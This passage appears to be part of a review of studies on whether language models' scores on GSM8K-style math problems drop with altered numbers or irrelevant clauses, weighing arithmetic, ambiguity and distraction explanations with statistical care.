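They refitted it up to 2,000 times on resampled data to see how much the last term could vary by chance. Eight of the 20 open models did significantly worse, and none did significantly better. But with 20 tests, about one should pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's loss remained significant. Gemma2-9b-it lost only 3.4 points in the rerun, which was not significant, although its original loss remains significant after the rough correction above. The rerun weakens the paper's general claim about altered numbers, but it did not include the OpenAI models, which did best.

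### Whether larger numbers explain the losses

Even if a model really does score lower on the variants, memorisation of the original questions may not be the cause. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers tests memorisation but also changes the problem's mathematical constraints. In GSM-Symbolic, the new numbers also made the problems slightly harder, because they tend to be larger than those in the originals.

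Mirzadeh and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They gave Gemma2-9b-it and Phi-3-medium at least 1,000 bare arithmetic problems for each operation and answer length. Both models got at least 98.7 per cent of additions and subtractions right for answers of up to four digits, and at least 95.5 per cent of multiplications and divisions. In Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions to GSM-P2 problems, 97.1 per cent of the calculations were still right.

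This is a good defence of the results on longer questions. If a GSM-P2 problem took eight calculations and any error spoiled the answer, arithmetic errors alone would still leave Gemma2-9b-it with a score of about 79 per cent, but it scored 41.8. The defence is weaker for GSM-Symbolic, because small differences in arithmetic accuracy accumulate. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9 per cent of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the variants. That difference would lower its score by about two points if each problem took four calculations, and by about four points if each took eight. Arithmetic could therefore account for a quarter to a half of the 7.9 points that the model lost against the matched originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no such checks for the OpenAI models.

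Other models are worse at addition. Ivanova and colleagues tested two of them on sums of different lengths and used the results to estimate how they would do on the problem about Sophie and the toys. With Apple's number ranges, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's calculations right 82.1 per cent of the time. With smaller ranges that include the original values, it would do so 86.6 per cent of the time. The 4.5-point difference is most of what the model lost on GSM-Symbolic, though one template may not represent the other 99. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

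For the eight open models with significant losses, Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers in the problems. In four of those models, the effect of a problem being a variant was no longer significant. The researchers also asked the models to write a short Python program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. With the standard prompt, Phi-2 scored 60.0 on the originals and 39.7 on the variants. When it wrote programs, it scored 63.0 on the originals and 66.6 on the variants, so it could evidently work out which calculations to do but could not do them reliably.

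Pattern matching remains a possible explanation for some models. Długosz and colleagues found no other explanation for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, whose score drops did not depend on the size of the numbers. But those drops were not significant under any other prompt the researchers tried, so the two models may just be sensitive to format.

Extra arithmetic training also helps small models. In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025), a model trained on a standard set of instructions did 44.4 per cent worse when the numbers in GSM8K problems changed. Adding arithmetic examples to the training reduced the drop to 25.9 per cent.

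Both groups of critics think that arithmetic slips should not count as failures of reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues divide a word problem into translating the text into operations, which takes reasoning, and carrying them out, which is mechanical. These steps are harder to separate in practice. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) increased the numbers in problems while keeping the structure the same, and found that eight of nine models made more logical errors as well as more arithmetic ones. A model that chooses the wrong operation because the numbers are large has a problem with reasoning, not just arithmetic. The exception was GPT-4o, which is consistent with its losing only 0.1 points on Apple's variants.

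### Tests since 2024

*MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic and found that all of them scored lower than on GSM8K. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every model, but the larger numbers in the variant questions could.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) avoids that difficulty by leaving the quantities unchanged. Its 677 pairs of GSM8K questions differ only in the characters' names or in how a number is written, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original question but not the altered one. Unlike a comparison of averages, this matches each question with its own variant, but counting flips in only one direction can still exaggerate fragility. A model that failed at random on 5 per cent of questions would flip on nearly 5 per cent of the pairs even if the changes had no effect. The number of flips from wrong to right would show how many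 of these flips were due to chance.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) reran the test on GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten variants of each template. It estimated the error by resampling whole templates instead of treating the 1,000 questions as independent, which accounts for the similarity between variants that the original paper's t-test ignored. It describes the basic test as saturated for these models, meaning that they have almost no room to improve. Spreads can reveal little about models this accurate, because at 99 per cent chance alone gives a spread of about one point, whether the model reasons or relies on memory.

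## Whether the loss on irrelevant clauses is a failure of reasoning

New names and numbers hardly changed the OpenAI models' scores, but irrelevant clauses greatly lowered them. At this level, chance moves a score on 100 questions by four or five points, and each GSM-NoOp average covers 50 such sets, so losses of 17.5 to 40 points are too large to be due to chance. Their implications for reasoning depend on whether the models misunderstood the questions or read them as a sensible person might.

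### How to measure the loss

The models' ranking depends on the measure. The table uses the scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported and adds two very weak models from Google, Gemma-7b-it and Gemma2b-it.

| Model | GSM8K, full | GSM-NoOp | Points lost | Share of score kept | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 77.4 | 17.5 | 82% | 4.4 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 66.0 | 29.1 | 69% | 6.9 |
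| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 63.1 | 32.0 | 66% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 54.1 | 40.0 | 57% | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 89.7 | 30.0 | 59.7 | 33% | 6.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 18.0 | 65.7 | 22% | 5.0 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 29.3 | 8.7 | 20.6 | 30% | 1.3 |
| Gemma2b-it | 12.1 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 34% | 1.1 |

Measured by points lost, Gemma2b-it looks like the most robust model in the table and Gemma-7b-it looks more robust than o1-mini, but only because both started with such low scores. Measuring how many times errors multiplied instead favors models that started with many errors, and makes GPT-4o-mini look worst because it started with few.

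The share of the score kept is the best of the three for this purpose. Suppose a no-op clause misleads a model on a fraction *q* of the questions it could otherwise solve, and never helps it. Then

GSM-NoOp score = GSM8K score × (1 − *q*)

and the share kept is simply 1 − *q*. On this assumption the clauses misled o1-preview on 18 per cent of the questions it could solve, GPT-4o on 34 per cent and Gemma-7b-it on 70 per cent. Using GSM-Symbolic as the baseline moves the OpenAI models' shares by two points or less.

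### Two mistakes by the o1 models

Mirzadeh and colleagues print two GSM-NoOp mistakes by o1-preview, and one is much harder to excuse than the other.

In the first, o1-preview answered $261.90 instead of $291 because it calculated the cost of Liam's school supplies using last year's prices, which were 10 per cent lower. But the question uses the word "now" for all three prices and for what Liam should pay.

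The wording is a little odd because the clause about inflation follows the word "assuming", which in school maths usually introduces something the reader needs. If the question was meant to list last year's prices and ask for today's, the total would rise to about $323. The wording may explain why the model used the 10 per cent, but no reading of the question makes $261.90 correct.

The second is the problem about how much more loaves cost than muffins when the buyer plans to donate some of each. Donating food does not change what it cost, so $60 is the better answer. But the donation is mentioned in an "if" clause attached to the question, so a reader could reasonably think the question is about the food that is left. Both o1 models answered $39, which is how much more the seven remaining $9 loaves cost than the eight remaining $3 muffins.

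o1-mini's written solution fits this explanation. It first gave the full costs, $90 and $30, and then turned to the cost of what "you're actually keeping". It had both numbers needed for the intended answer in front of it and went on to answer a different question. A teacher would probably mark $39 wrong, but the mistake is in interpreting an awkward sentence, and the calculation that follows is sound.

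These two answers and o1-mini's answer to the kiwi problem are the only o1 mistakes the paper includes. Three examples are too few to show how many of the other clauses are like the inflation clause and how many are like the donation.

### The objection that the clauses look relevant

People who set a problem normally mention only what the solver needs, so a reader may reasonably suspect that a no-op clause matters.

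An older test, GSM-IC, is less open to this objection. It adds unrelated sentences to GSM8K questions, such as one about the shoe size of somebody's brother. *DIMSUM* (2025), a paper on how the clauses of a maths problem relate to one another, leaves GSM-IC out of its tests for this reason, noting that the shoe size connects to nothing else in the story and makes the text awkward. A reader can dismiss such a sentence as irrelevant, but the printed GSM-NoOp clauses are joined to the rest of the problem by "but", "assuming" or "if", so the reader has some grounds to look for a use for them.

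Mirzadeh and colleagues showed four open models eight worked examples that contained no-op clauses and solutions that ignored them. Accuracy rose slightly for Llama3-8b-instruct, from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent, but fell for Phi-3-medium from 29.4 to 22.6, for Mistral-7b from 16.2 to 14.5 and for Gemma-2b from 4.7 to 3.1. If the models had merely misjudged what the questioner wanted, the examples should have corrected the mistake.

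This reply is fair for those four models but not for OpenAI's, which may be much better at picking up an unstated rule from examples. Results on GSM-IC also count against the reply. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that example problems with irrelevant context made models more robust.

The spreads offer a better argument against the objection. Apple's researchers wrote the no-op clauses into the templates, so all 50 variants of a question share the same clause, apart from its names and numbers. If o1-preview had treated the same 23 clauses as relevant every time and ignored the other 77, it would have scored 77 on every set, with a spread of zero. Its actual spread was 3.8 points, close to the 4.2 expected if it were equally likely to get every question wrong. Unless mistakes within a set were linked, o1-preview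 must often have solved one variant and failed another with the same clause. Some of this inconsistency comes from the randomness in o1's answers, but GPT-4o, which ran without that randomness, shows the same pattern (a spread of 4.5 points, against an expected 4.8). Whether small kiwis count should not depend on how many there are, so a model that had settled on a sensible reading of each clause would have been more consistent.

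The paper doesn't compare the models with people, so its results don't show whether careful adults would lose fewer than 17.5 points on the same questions, or whether they would make mistakes on the same clauses. Irrelevant information does affect people. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites the Flanker Task, a psychological experiment in which people respond more slowly and less accurately as distractors increase. But that task tests quick responses, and a maths problem leaves time to think. A study by Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs, cited in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025), is more relevant because it examines the cognitive and linguistic skills that predict success at word problems with and without irrelevant information. The most useful comparison would be to give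 people Apple's own questions and count the wrong answers for each irrelevant clause.

### A rerun with audited clauses

The March 2026 rerun of Apple's test, on GPT-4o and two Claude models, was also meant to measure how much ambiguity matters. The researchers didn't have Apple's clauses, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published examples as a guide. They discarded the malformed clauses, which left 945. Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of them, about 12 per cent, as irrelevant.

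Across all 945 questions, the loss was nearly the same as in Apple's paper. On the 117 questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models had reasonably guessed that the extra information mattered.

A sample of 117 questions is large enough to detect a loss of 30 points, though a true loss of two or three points could easily be missed.

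The two auditors agreed poorly. Their kappa was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and Claude Opus kept 36 per cent of the clauses while GPT-5.5 kept 12. This disagreement makes the result more robust, because the loss disappeared whichever auditor's selection was used. If GPT-4o lost nothing on the 36 per cent and still lost about 32 points overall, it must have lost about 50 on the rest. The auditors' labels evidently track something that strongly affects the models' scores.

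It is less clear that this something is ambiguity. Both auditors are language models, and a model will probably label a clause ambiguous if the clause would mislead it. The audit could then remove the clauses that are hard for language models, even those a person would find clear.

The published examples suggest that this happened at least sometimes. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could plainly change the answer. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause about some items having been on sale for €12 last month. That clause closely resembles the one about last year's prices in Liam's problem, which a careful reader can safely ignore. In one clause that GPT-5.5 kept, four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, and few solvers would be tempted to use that information.

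The similar loss before the audit is also only weak evidence that the new clauses resemble Apple's, since two sets of questions can be equally hard for different reasons. The rerun did not include o1-preview or o1-mini. The researchers call GPT-4o the strongest model in the original paper, but o1-preview scored 14 points higher on GSM-NoOp. So the rerun supports the ambiguity objection for GPT-4o, but did not test whether ambiguity explains o1-preview's mistakes.

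### Clauses chosen by people

For *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, a model proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one that did not affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract. They then read a random sample of the finished questions to check that the clauses met both criteria.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, fell from 95.0 per cent on GSM-Symbolic to 78.0 with these clauses. With neutral filler of the same length instead, it scored 94.1 when the filler contained no number and 89.8 when it contained the same number as the no-op clause. The extra length therefore lowered the score by about one point, and the stray number lowered it by about four more. The remaining 12 points came from the clause's meaning.

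A capable model still lost 17 points even though people had checked these clauses, which is evidence that ambiguity doesn't explain the whole loss. This evidence is not decisive, because the researchers wanted clauses that were hard to ignore, and such clauses may also seem relevant.

Apple's test may have been harsher than necessary. Gemma-2-9b-it lost 30 points with the newer study's clauses, from 85.9 to 55.6, but 57 points in Apple's paper, from 79.1 to 22.3. Apple's clauses may have been more misleading or ambiguous. Apple's prompts also included worked examples that may have encouraged models to use every number, while the newer study's prompts had none.

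The researchers then looked for where the mistake arises inside Llama, which processes text in 80 successive layers. For questions that it got right with filler but wrong with a no-op clause, they overwrote its internal record of the no-op question with its record of the filler question, one layer at a time. Overwriting a layer up to layer 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. They infer that the layers between 22 and 36 select which operations to carry out, and that the no-op clause disrupts this selection.

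They also identified 134 attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that make the model less likely to use the clause. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51 per cent of the failures, compared with 19 per cent for randomly chosen heads. The researchers conclude that the failures come from one stage "rather than a global breakdown of reasoning".

That seems right for this model, and it counts against the idea that there is no orderly procedure to go wrong. But it doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or interpreted the question differently, because a model that took the clause to be relevant, for good reasons or bad, would also form a different plan.

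### Distraction in later models

Yang and colleagues avoided the ambiguity problem in GSM-DC by building questions in which the extra information cannot matter. A program creates a network of quantities, picks the chain of steps that leads to the answer, and adds quantities that the chain does not use. A question might ask for the number of meat markets on the arts campus and also state how many supermarkets the engineering campus has. The text is stilted, but the question is unambiguous.

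Models still did worse with more distractors. On five-step problems, going from one distractor to 15 cut the share of solutions with every step right from 43 to 19 per cent for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26 to 2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The accuracy of final answers, a less strict measure, fell less. Yang and colleagues also found that training on problems with many distractors made models more robust, even on kinds of problem outside the training set. Mirzadeh and colleagues had doubted that training would help, but their training questions contained no irrelevant clauses.

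GSM-DC did not include any of OpenAI's o-series, the reasoning models that began with o1. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) did test reasoning models in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. They added one of three sentences to 225 maths problems: advice about saving money, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, or a question suggesting a wrong answer. In their main result, the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, tripled from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent.

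The tripling makes the effect of the added sentences look much larger than it is, because a problem counts as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If 1.5 per cent is R1's error rate on a single attempt, three attempts with no added sentence would produce at least one error about 4.4 per cent of the time. Individually, the advice raised R1's errors by a factor of 1.7 and the misleading question by a factor of 2.0, while the fact about cats had no effect. For o1, Rajeev and colleagues report only the length of the answers, which grew by more than half in 26 per cent of cases.

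Their search for such sentences is still relevant to the dispute about GSM-NoOp. They checked by hand the altered problems that had fooled R1 and found that only 60 per cent kept their original meaning. Language models had written those alterations and had been told to preserve the meaning, so it is plausible that many machine-written no-op clauses also change the question.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning can make models more easily distracted. A typical prompt in their simple counting test mentions an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements about things such as probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between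 85 and 90 per cent. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 scored 70 per cent on its shortest answers and 30 per cent on its longest.

The R1 figures come from sampling five answers to each question and sorting them by length, so the model may have written more because it was confused, rather than become confused by reasoning longer. Claude Opus 4 also became less accurate with more reasoning when the researchers set the amount themselves, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the sorting method on other tasks and found that, with distractors present, longer answers were less accurate for every model and every task.

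Gema and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. The models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use all the information in the prompt. This closely resembles the cooperative reading that defenders of the models describe, but here it is clearly a mistake, because any sensible person would answer two. OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, was more stable, perhaps partly because it reasoned more briefly. On GSM-IC, the older test with stray sentences, longer reasoning didn't make any of the models worse.

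In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the full version of o1, using a different kind of distraction. They replaced digits and signs with words, so that the sum 34825 + 6071 read "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The prompt included the key to the code and an instruction to do the calculation. GPT-4o always recognised that it had a sum to do. o1 usually did too, but when the coded sum formed a question or a request, it sometimes answered that instead. With only five sums, each repeated ten times at every level of difficulty, the experiment is too small to show how common this is. But the instruction was explicit, so ambiguity does not excuse these mistakes, and GPT-4o avoided them without o1's training in extended reasoning.
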